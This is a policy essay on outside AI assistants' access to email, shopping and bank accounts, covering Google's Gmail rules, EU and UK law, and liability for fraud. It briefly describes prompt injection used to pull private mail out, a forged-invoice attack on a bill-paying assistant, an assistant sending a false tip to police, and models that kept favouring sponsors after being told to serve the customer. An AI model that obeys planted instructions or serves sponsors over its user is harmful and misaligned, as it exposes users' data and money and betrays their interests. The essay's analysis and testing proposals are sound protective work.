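Preventing an assistant from sending email makes it safer, because sending is the easiest way for an attacker to use planted instructions to get private mail out of the account.

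Other gaps are harder to explain as safety measures. The public Gmail server can create a draft but can't edit one, so an assistant that wants to change its wording has to write a second draft and leave the first behind. Editing a draft is no more dangerous than creating one, and the server lets assistants put mail in the trash, which is surely riskier. This looks more like an unfinished product than a safety rule or a plan to hurt competitors. Google says it is working to close the gap between the old APIs and the new servers, but developers have to move by 1 February whether or not it has finished.

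The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from developers and business customers. Peter Liu, co-founder of Compound, which makes agents for financial services, has to rebuild the software that brings in his customers' calendars. He thinks Google wants agents to use MCP so that it can constrain them. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the firm might have to leave Gmail because "You are in their walled garden." Joshua McKenty, who runs the security company Polyguard, uses a startup's agent to sort his mail and Claude to draft his replies. He worries that Google will give its own agents privileges that other companies' agents don't get.

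### Whether Gemini faces the same terms

A Google spokesperson told The Information that the company's own agents, including the Gemini agent it unveiled for business customers in October, are subject to the same rules. The spokesperson said the rules were meant to "safeguard user data and protect our infrastructure from automated misuse". If Gemini does face the same confirmations and can use only the same tools, that addresses much of McKenty's worry.

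Applying the same rule to every assistant doesn't fully remove Google's advantage, because the rule can cost companies different amounts. If OpenAI pays Google $25,000 a day, it loses that money, but if Google charges its own assistant, Gemini, the same fee, the money stays within Google.

The limits on stored data also affect Google's competitors more than Google. An outside assistant that has to discard its profile of a user every month can't build up the memories that make an assistant hard to leave, which is good for users who want to switch. But Google still has the user's mail, so Gemini can reread it at any time.

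Google's rules for outside developers differ most clearly from its own practice on training. It forbids them to train models on Workspace data or use that data to build a competing Workspace product, but Google itself trains on summaries and excerpts of some users' connected mail. The training ban protects people like Daniel, and it also reserves valuable training data for Google.

Google also influences what data a competitor's assistant receives. Its MCP tools return summaries instead of raw data, which lowers the developer's token costs and keeps more private material inside Google. The competitor's answers then depend on what Google's software includes. If a summary of a client's email left out the new meeting time, the architect would blame Claude for Google's omission.

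### The foreclosure argument

In competition economics, foreclosure is when a company that controls something its rivals need withholds it from them or supplies a worse version. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, use the word more broadly to mean the loss of software that serves its users' interests. They compare four older technologies that promised to act for users: ad blockers, recommendation systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters. They argue that in each case, companies made technical choices that settled political questions about whose interests the software would serve, and that outsiders then found these choices hard to challenge.

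Their example from Google's own history is a change to how ad blockers work in Chrome. Ad blockers used to inspect each request a web page made and cancel the ones that fetched ads. In 2019 Google announced a redesign that requires ad blockers to give Chrome a list of blocking rules in advance and limits the number of rules. Google didn't ban any ad blockers, and it justified the change on security and performance grounds. The justification had some merit, because the old design gave malicious extensions the same broad powers. But Google is also the largest seller of the ads that these programs block.

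The Gmail case closely resembles the Chrome case. In both, Google changed what the products can do without banning them, and gave a security reason that is at least partly right. Developers still disagree about how much blocking power they lost in Chrome, and people who wanted the old version could move to Firefox, which kept it. Leaving Gmail is harder than changing browsers because it means moving years of mail and giving everyone a new address. However, email is an open standard, so people who leave can still write to everyone who stays.

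Gamba and colleagues found that inboxes improved substantially over the same period in which people outside the industry lost their organised means of challenging how spam filtering worked. By this argument, Google's rules could make assistants safer for their users while leaving developers and users with less say over what assistants may do. Proving that a rule improves security therefore wouldn't settle whether Google should be the one to make it.

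Four cases can't show that assistants will develop the same way, and Gamba and colleagues concede that simpler explanations, such as better spam classifiers outpacing spammers, fit particular moments well. They are most concerned about MCP itself. Anthropic has given the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose governing board consists of platform providers and gives users' organisations no formal standing. The Gmail dispute suggests that the standard matters less than who runs the server. Even if consumer groups ran the foundation, they couldn't make Google offer a "send" tool, because MCP specifies how an assistant calls a tool but lets each server's owner decide which tools to offer.

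### Amazon, the banks and Salesforce

Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant could shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon complained that Comet hid that software was doing the shopping. Perplexity replied that an assistant should have the same rights as the customer it works for.

Amazon has a reasonable objection to assistants that pose as human customers, because a shop that can't tell software from customers can't report the software's mistakes to anyone. But when a developer makes oversight possible by identifying its assistant, it also lets the platform block it. That is a good reason to want some limit on when platforms may do so.

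In September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from its store, while Shopify, whose software runs other companies' online shops, let it in. Parekh reports that Amazon and Meta were in talks by late November, and sees blocks like this as opening bids in a negotiation over who gets paid. Amazon's and Shopify's businesses fit that reading. Amazon sells advertising alongside its products and has its own shopping assistant, and advertisers gain nothing from Muse if it goes straight to the best product. Shopify earns money when its merchants make sales, so it gains from any assistant that brings a buyer. Security may also explain part of the difference, since someone who hijacked Muse could do a lot of damage in an Amazon account with a saved card.

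The big banks started locking agents out of customers' accounts in October, according to Parekh. They have a stronger security reason to do this than shops do, because a payment to a thief is hard to recover and the bank may have to refund it. They also profit from customers who don't pay attention to their interest rates. Someone with $10,000 in an account paying 0.5% interest would earn $350 more a year if an assistant moved the money to one paying 4%, and the first bank would lose a cheap deposit. A bank worried only about theft could let assistants read balances but block them from making payments. If it also blocks them from reading balances, it may be protecting customers' privacy, but it also stops the assistant from detecting the low rate.

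Salesforce owns the workplace chat service Slack. In 2025 it changed Slack's terms to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk and storing them, which many AI search products did to answer questions quickly. As with Google's 30-day limit, this keeps private messages, including those of colleagues who never agreed to share them, out of other companies' databases. Salesforce also sells its own AI search and agents for Slack.

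### Telling a safety rule from the exclusion of rivals

The most direct test of Google's claim to treat everyone alike would be to give Gemini and an outside assistant the same 100 tasks in identical mailboxes, then count how often each had to ask for confirmation and record which actions it couldn't take. Anyone with two accounts could do this. If Gemini could edit drafts or respond to new mail immediately and the outside assistant couldn't, Google would need to show that the outside assistant was riskier. It might be able to, since it knows Gemini's safeguards from the inside, so the difference alone wouldn't prove bad intent.

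Google's restriction would look like a safety rule if Google published its security requirements and gave any developer that met them the same sending tools as its partners. It would look like exclusion if small developers passed the same audit as Anthropic but could still only create drafts. Claude's access is weak evidence of how Google treats competitors in general, because Google is also an investor in Anthropic.

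If Amazon readmits an unchanged Muse in return for a share of sales, security can't have been the main obstacle. Readmitting it after Meta has added a confirmation step or agreed to identify its agent would be consistent with a safety concern.

Google could also publish how many harmful messages its confirmations stop after February and how many harmless ones users reject by mistake. A fall in thefts from mailboxes would be stronger evidence for the rules than any statement of their purpose. The count would have to include thefts by assistants that work through the browser. Otherwise, Google could report a success when attackers had only switched to those assistants.

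## What law can change

Most of the laws that apply to AI assistants predate them. Data protection law limits what an assistant may read and keep, and AI safety law can require someone to supervise it. Competition law can force a platform to give an assistant access. If an assistant does damage, liability and consumer law help determine who pays. The main rules stood as follows on 5 December 2026.

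| Rule | Status |
| --- | --- |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In application since 2018 |
| UK code of practice on AI and automated decisions | Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 oblige the regulator to write one |
| EU AI Act: telling people they are dealing with AI | In application since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: human oversight and logs for high-risk systems | Starts on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
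| EU order opening Android to rival assistants | Adopted on 16 July 2026; Google has until 1 August 2027 for most of it |
| US open-banking rule | Final since 2024; a court blocked enforcement in 2025, and the regulator is rewriting it |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### What an assistant may read and keep

The GDPR requires an organisation that uses personal data to have a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, and a specific purpose. The organisation may use only the data it needs for that purpose. Britain kept much the same rules after it left the EU.

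*Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns organisations against giving an agent information just because it might be useful one day, and against defining the agent's purpose so broadly that it covers anything the agent might do. Access to a whole mailbox fits badly with this advice. The report is not formal guidance, as A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out, but the ICO (2026) plans to publish dedicated guidance on agents in 2026/27.

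The architect's practice would find the ICO's advice hard to follow. It is responsible for how its assistant uses clients' data, but it has to accept every permission the assistant requests when it connects Gmail. The developer could offer narrower permissions, but the GDPR only encourages software makers to help customers design for privacy. The duty to do so falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which for a business account is usually the customer.

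In a household, legal responsibility falls on the assistant's developer rather than the user. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so Maya has no legal duty to protect Daniel's email about his illness. The developer needs a legal basis for handling the email, and must meet stricter conditions because it concerns health. It should also tell Daniel that it has his data, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A company with hundreds of millions of people like Daniel to contact would surely rely on that exception.

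On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) took the most forceful action so far. The DPC is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), several companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extract from private messages, but promised not to after some weeks of talks with the DPC. The DPC calls such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and considers it a breach of the GDPR.

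This protects Daniel without requiring him or Maya to do anything. It also counts against the argument that policy always arrives too late. But this was an easy case, because the companies had only planned the training and nobody had to give up a product they relied on.

The DPC did not name the companies, so Daniel can't find out whether the promise covers Maya's assistant. It also didn't say whether a summary of an email counts as a private communication, which matters because Google trains on summaries and excerpts of connected mail. The promise is only about training, so it doesn't stop a developer from saving Daniel's diagnosis as a memory or using Maya's mail to choose her ads.

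Spain's regulator has focused on users. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) summarises the ten recommendations the regulator published in October, which include granting read-only access where possible, limiting an agent to specific folders or calendars, and avoiding "always allow". The regulator warns that users may be responsible for actions they authorised, and that their permission does not cover other people's data. This is good advice, but few users can follow all of it, because the main email connectors don't let them choose folders.

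### When the AI Act requires oversight

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the duties that would do most to restore oversight. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months.

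Most email assistants will not have to meet these requirements. A system is high-risk if it serves a safety function in certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose falls in one of eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education or policing. Rescheduling meetings is in neither group. The European Commission says in its published answers about the Act that agents are not a separate category and that the lowest risk class carries no obligations. When the Commission drafted the law, it expected about 85% of AI systems to be in that class.

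The architect's assistant could become high-risk if the practice used it to rank job applicants. The practice might then take on a developer's legal duties, which are heavier than a user's, because it would be giving a general-purpose product a high-risk use. A developer that advertises its assistant to recruiters can't avoid those duties with a line in its terms of service. VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets* reports that regulators will also look at marketing, demonstrations and sales messages.

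The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Its stated reasons were late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities, and a heavier burden on companies than expected. None of these means that firms could no longer do without the systems, so the postponement isn't good evidence for the dependence argument. A second postponement would be harder to attribute to these reasons.

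A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. Assistants change so often that few would stay exempt for long, unless regulators treat a new underlying model as a minor update.

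Even where Article 14 applies, a company could formally comply with a supervisor who approves everything. The law requires that the supervisor be able to step in and be aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, but it does not set a minimum share of mistakes the supervisor must catch. Anthropic's testers refused few of the planted commands, so regulators would learn more from the results of such a test than from a description of the approval screen.

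The Act already places one duty on developers of ordinary assistants. Since August, they have had to design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless that is obvious. This might help a client who gets an automatic reply from the architect. But the developer could argue that the assistant was only helping the architect write, and the outcome probably depends on whether the architect ever saw the message.

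### Competition law and access to phones and banks

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to give competitors the same access to certain functions that their own products have. The decision described in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* applies this rule to Android phones by requiring Google to open 11 features to rival assistants free of charge. Users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice, let it read what is on the screen, and have it do tasks in other apps, including Gmail and Calendar.

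The order goes further than Google's new Workspace rules, but only on phones. On an Android phone in the EU, an assistant that can draft but not send emails through Google's servers should eventually be able to send them through the Gmail app. The order doesn't cover Google's servers. The Commission also decided in 2023 not to bring Gmail itself under the DMA, because it accepted Google's argument that Gmail was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

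Google may require assistants to pass a privacy and security check before using five of the most sensitive features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this gives Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's April draft had removed. But independent certifiers will take part, and Google must decide on each application within four weeks and can't add commercial conditions.

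Forcing companies to share features can also delay their release. According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026), Apple's new Siri was absent from the EU at the launch of iOS 27 because of the DMA's rules on sharing access. Google instead launched Gemini on Android first and dealt with the regulators later. Apple's delay benefits anyone who wants to slow the spread of assistants, but it is a side effect that regulators can't count on, because the rule is meant to give people more assistants to choose from.

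In the United States, the main dispute over compulsory access concerns bank accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles consumers to their financial data and defines "consumer" to include an individual's "agent, trustee, or representative." In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share this data for free. Banks sued, and in October 2025 a court blocked enforcement of the rule while the bureau reconsidered it.

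By August 2026 the CFPB was moving to let banks charge fees for data access, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (2026). Berry (2026), in *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*, reported that the administration was reviewing the proposal before its release. The rewrite may not settle the matter, because experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue over the fees (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

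The meaning of "representative" may matter more for assistants than the fees. When the bureau reopened the rule in 2025, it asked whether a representative must owe the consumer a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of loyalty that a trustee has. If it must, an assistant whose developer takes commissions might have no right to the data.

### A forged invoice

Suppose the architect's practice is in Dublin. It has connected an assistant to its mailbox and, through a licensed payment service, to its bank. It tells the assistant to pay bills as they arrive. A thief emails the practice a copy of a structural engineer's real invoice for €18,000 with the bank details changed. The assistant matches the invoice to a project and sets up the payment.

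EU payment law requires an approval prompt that the assistant's developer can't remove. For most online payments, the bank must show the customer the amount and the payee and ask them to confirm with two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number. The thief's account probably isn't in the engineer's name, so the partner who confirms the payment should see a warning.

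If she ignores the warning, the practice will normally bear the loss, and it will still owe the engineer €18,000. If the bank failed to check the name, it has to refund the money. If she had given the assistant her security codes so it could confirm payments itself, the bank would probably argue that she was grossly negligent and refuse to refund the money.

| Area of law | What it required beforehand | What it does about the loss |
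| --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection | The practice needed a legal basis, a purpose and adequate security for the mail | Nothing, since it compensates people for misuse of their personal data |
| AI Act | No human approval and no logs, because paying bills is not a high-risk use | Nothing |
| Open banking | The bank had to let the licensed payment service connect | Nothing by itself |
| Payment law | The bank had to confirm the customer's identity and check the payee's name | The bank refunds the practice if it skipped the check |
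| Product liability | The software had to be reasonably safe | Nothing, since it compensates only individuals and excludes purely financial loss |
| Contract | The developer had to do what it promised | Depends on the terms, which often cap what a business can claim |

The new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, for the first time. An individual could claim compensation under it if a defective assistant destroyed their family photos. Someone who only lost money to a forged invoice could not, and neither could Daniel if the assistant exposed his diagnosis, unless the exposure caused him medically recognised psychological harm. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

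A British practice might well get its money back. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 to people, charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending money. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, and it is unclear whether letting an assistant pay bills the customer hasn't read would count.

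American law is harsher on customers. A bank that followed a reasonable security procedure can usually leave a business with the loss, and it may pay by account number even if the name is wrong. A consumer has more protection against unauthorised payments, but loses much of it by giving someone else the means to use the account. The rules leave open whether an AI assistant counts as "someone else".

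So in none of these places does the developer clearly pay. This matters because the developer could often prevent the loss most cheaply, for instance by having the assistant compare the bank details on a new invoice with those on earlier ones. Suppose 200,000 businesses use the product, and each year one in 1,000 pays a forged invoice averaging €18,000. The losses come to €3.6 million. If a check costing the developer €500,000 a year stopped 80% of them, it would save €2.88 million. The developer would find the check worthwhile once it bore this share of the losses:

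€500,000 ÷ €2,880,000 = 17%

A rule that moved even a fifth of the cost to the developer would therefore be enough here. The British rule puts the cost on banks, which gives them a reason to improve their own checks and also to keep assistants out of accounts altogether.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* why courts may hesitate to make anyone pay for harm caused by AI agents. Few legal systems hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or control, and an employer or client is usually liable only for what their representative had authority to do. An instruction such as "pay our bills" leaves that authority vague. They consider one alternative, which is to let an agent be sued in its own name and hold assets that a court could seize. The ICO rejects the idea that agents are legal entities. A developer could also give the agent only €100, and the victim could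 then collect no more than that from it.

The law is clearer when a business uses an assistant to deal with the public. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In March 2026 Britain's competition authority published guidance on how consumer law applies to businesses that use agents (Gray and Lethaby, 2026, *What new ICO and CMA guidance means*). If the architect's assistant told a homeowner that a design had planning permission when it didn't, the practice couldn't blame the software.

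### Where the aims conflict

The Android order will let more companies read a phone's screen. The phone's owner has to consent, but the person they are chatting with does not. If Daniel sent his news to Maya's Android phone, the order would let her show it to any certified assistant, not just Gemini. According to the Commission's description, apps can decide which stored data and structured tasks they share with assistants. For features that read or operate the screen, which worry Signal most, the description mentions only the user's consent.

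Privacy and competition law are compatible up to a point, because the GDPR still applies to whoever gets the data. If the DPC is right that training on private messages breaches the GDPR, neither Google nor its rivals can legally do it. The two laws conflict more over confirmation prompts. The Commission forbids Google from burdening rival assistants with "additional user friction", and a confirmation before each message is friction. Google could keep the prompt if Gemini required it too. That would be good for oversight, but having to treat Gemini and its rivals alike also gives Google a reason to remove the prompt from all of them.

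Sharing search data raises a similar problem, because the people who typed the searches chose Google, not the rivals that would receive the data. On the day of the Android order, the Commission also told Google to give rival search engines data that only Google can collect at scale (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

The other serious conflict is over how long to keep records. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its writers' own views, suggests that assistants delete conversations automatically after three months. That would limit what a hacker could steal. But if the architect's practice paid the forged invoice on 2 March and its accountant noticed the fraud on 15 June, the conversation would already be gone, and nobody could tell whether the assistant had missed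 a warning or never received one.

The developer could solve most of this by deleting the conversation after three months and keeping a short entry for each action for a year. For the invoice, the entry would record the time, the tool, the amount, the receiving account and a reference number for the email that prompted the payment. The email itself is still in the practice's mailbox. The GDPR lets organisations keep data they need for legal claims, so a log like this is easier to defend than a full transcript. But a list of everyone a person has paid or written to still reveals a lot, even without the messages themselves.

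### What earlier rules achieved

Consent banners, the best-known result of European privacy law, show how poorly a consent requirement can work. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined banners on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimum legal conditions. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the opt-out button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A law that only required assistants to ask before reading a user's email would probably lead to similar screens, because the company that wants the data would design the question.

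Limits on companies have had more effect than requests for consent. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compared European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26% less data relative to the American ones. This shows that a general privacy law can change what firms hold. It doesn't prove that people's privacy improved by the same amount, since a firm could delete old logs and keep its most sensitive files.

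The GDPR also had harmful effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) estimate that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's Android store to leave and cut the number of new ones by about half. Some of these apps surely wouldn't be missed, but the drop in new ones also kept out a few that would have become popular. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% soon after the law took effect. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, and Google's position strengthened relative to its competitors.

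Strict rules on mailbox access could also favor large companies. A company like Google, which already holds the mail and employs hundreds of lawyers, can comply with a new legal requirement more easily than a startup can. Exempting small developers would help them but leave their users less protected, and an assistant with 5,000 customers can harm each of them as much as one with 500 million.

Open banking gave British customers a right to share their bank account data. Britain made its nine largest banks build a common way to do this, starting in January 2018, and about 15 million people and businesses were using it by mid-2025. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2025) found that investment in financial startups rose after governments adopted policies like this one. In Britain, sharing data also helped small businesses find new lenders.

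That study by Babina and colleagues includes a model in which borrowers with good records share their data to get cheaper loans. Lenders then become suspicious of anyone who doesn't, and charge them more. People who want to keep their mail private from assistants could face something similar. If most clients let an assistant arrange their meetings and payments, a firm might start charging extra to those who still phone. People could still legally refuse an assistant access, but they would pay more for doing so.

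The British scheme took more than seven years to reach about 15 million users, even though a regulator had ordered the banks to set up and pay for a common technical standard. The United States passed its access right in 2010 and was still arguing about the details in 2026. An access right evidently doesn't achieve much without a standard and someone to enforce it.

### What regulators can find out

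Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law creates corporations, and that people take for granted that corporations own what they invent. A legislature that lets developers keep secret what they know about their agents could also require them to disclose some of it.

The EU's reform gives its AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises. The office can demand information, carry out inspections and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. A developer that takes in €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could face a penalty of up to €5 million for each day it refused to answer. But these powers are for enforcing the AI Act, which requires very little of an ordinary email assistant.

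Data protection regulators have a wider remit. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the DPC expects more cases about agents. By talking with companies, the DPC can object before a launch, as it did over training on private messages, but outsiders see only the result it chooses to announce.

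Reporting duties don't help when the company hasn't noticed the problem. The GDPR gives an organisation 72 hours to report a serious data breach, counted from when it becomes aware of the breach. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. The tip wasn't a data breach in this sense, but if it had been, Anthropic could have reported it on the 75th day and still met the deadline. Companies that monitor their agents badly therefore have to report less. The ICO also doubts whether organisations will manage to monitor growing numbers of agents, and thinks they may have to rely on other agents to do it.

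Regulators could get some of the information without asking companies for it. They could open ordinary accounts, connect an assistant to a mailbox full of made-up emails and send it forged invoices. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, they could be about 95% confident that that kind of forgery succeeds less than 1% of the time. Publishing the results for each product would let customers compare assistants on safety, which they can't easily do now. The test wouldn't cover forgeries the regulators hadn't thought of, so they would need to add new ones every few months.

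### Identification, default limits and loyalty

Hadfield and Koh suggest that an agent might have to be registered to a person or company before it can make contracts or payments. In the forged-invoice case, the bank's records would then show that an assistant had set up the payment and who was legally responsible for it. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that governments might license agents for fields such as law and finance, as they license people.

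Criminals won't register their agents, but banks could refuse payments from unregistered ones. A stronger objection to registration is that platforms such as Amazon could use identification to shut out competitors. A registration law would need a second rule defining when a platform may refuse a registered agent, and the Android order's ban on extra commercial conditions is a possible model. Without such a rule, registration might leave users with only the assistants that platforms own.

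Default limits on permissions would take effect earlier. A law could require assistants to start with read-only access to recent mail and ask for permission again after 30 days. People tend to keep defaults, so this would reduce ongoing access even for users who never open their settings. It would also help the architect's practice follow the ICO's advice.

But an assistant that keeps hitting its limits annoys people, and developers can exploit that. The first time Maya's assistant failed to find an old booking, it could offer a button marked "Fix this" that gave it access to ten years of mail with one tap. Experience with consent banners suggests many people would press it. A default limit would last longer if the law also covered how developers may ask people to lift it, for example by requiring the extra access to end when the task does.

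A duty of loyalty would require the developer to put users' interests ahead of its own, as a lawyer or trustee must. Legal scholars have proposed such a duty for technology companies for years, and Genasci Smith, Wu and King's work on loyal assistants takes a similar approach. The duty could cover conduct that no permission setting can control, such as recommending a sponsor's €900 flight to someone who would prefer the €500 one.

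Lina Khan and David Pozen made the strongest case against a legal duty of loyalty to users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, they argue, and a firm that earns its money from advertising can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. A court would have to read the duty either as a ban on the business model or as a vague promise to behave reasonably. Developers might also be unable to make their models loyal, since some models kept favouring sponsors after researchers told them to act only for the customer.

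The law could forbid a developer to take payment from a seller, such as a commission, for a purchase its assistant makes through a user's connected account. A regulator could check compliance in the company's accounts, without having to judge whether the assistant had booked the best hotel. Developers could still charge for subscriptions. They could also still recommend their own products, and Amazon and Google both have many.

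Default limits would help people like Daniel more than the other proposals would, because less of their mail would reach an assistant. Neither identification nor loyalty to Maya would help Daniel much.

### Pending in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Bills that the current US Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new one convenes in January 2027, so the incoming members would have to reintroduce them. One that could be reintroduced is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm caused by defective design or missing warnings. Two House committee chairmen have proposed that products list the AI models inside them, and that proposal would also need a new sponsor. The CFPB can continue with its open-banking rule whatever Congress does.

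In May, the European Commission published draft guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Its view of agents is less developed. Bertuzzi reported in April that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks they pose (*AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interest" when they develop AI. Depending on the final wording, this could strengthen or weaken the DPC's position on private messages.

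A 2025 law relaxed Britain's ban on some fully automated decisions but required safeguards, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) must now write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) advises businesses to start assessing their use of AI now, including tools they buy.

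China has no general AI law, although its cabinet, the State Council, put one on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024. Its 2021 privacy law already bars companies from using automated decisions to offer people unreasonably different prices. That rule comes closer than most Western rules to addressing assistants that recommend more expensive flights to richer users, but it may not cover an assistant that changes which flights people see without changing the prices.

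The next fixed date for outside assistants is 1 February 2027, when Google's Workspace rules take effect. Google must also publish draft terms by then on which rival assistants can qualify for the restricted Android features. The Commission and Google's competitors will be able to comment on the Android terms before they become final, but Google alone decides the Workspace rules.
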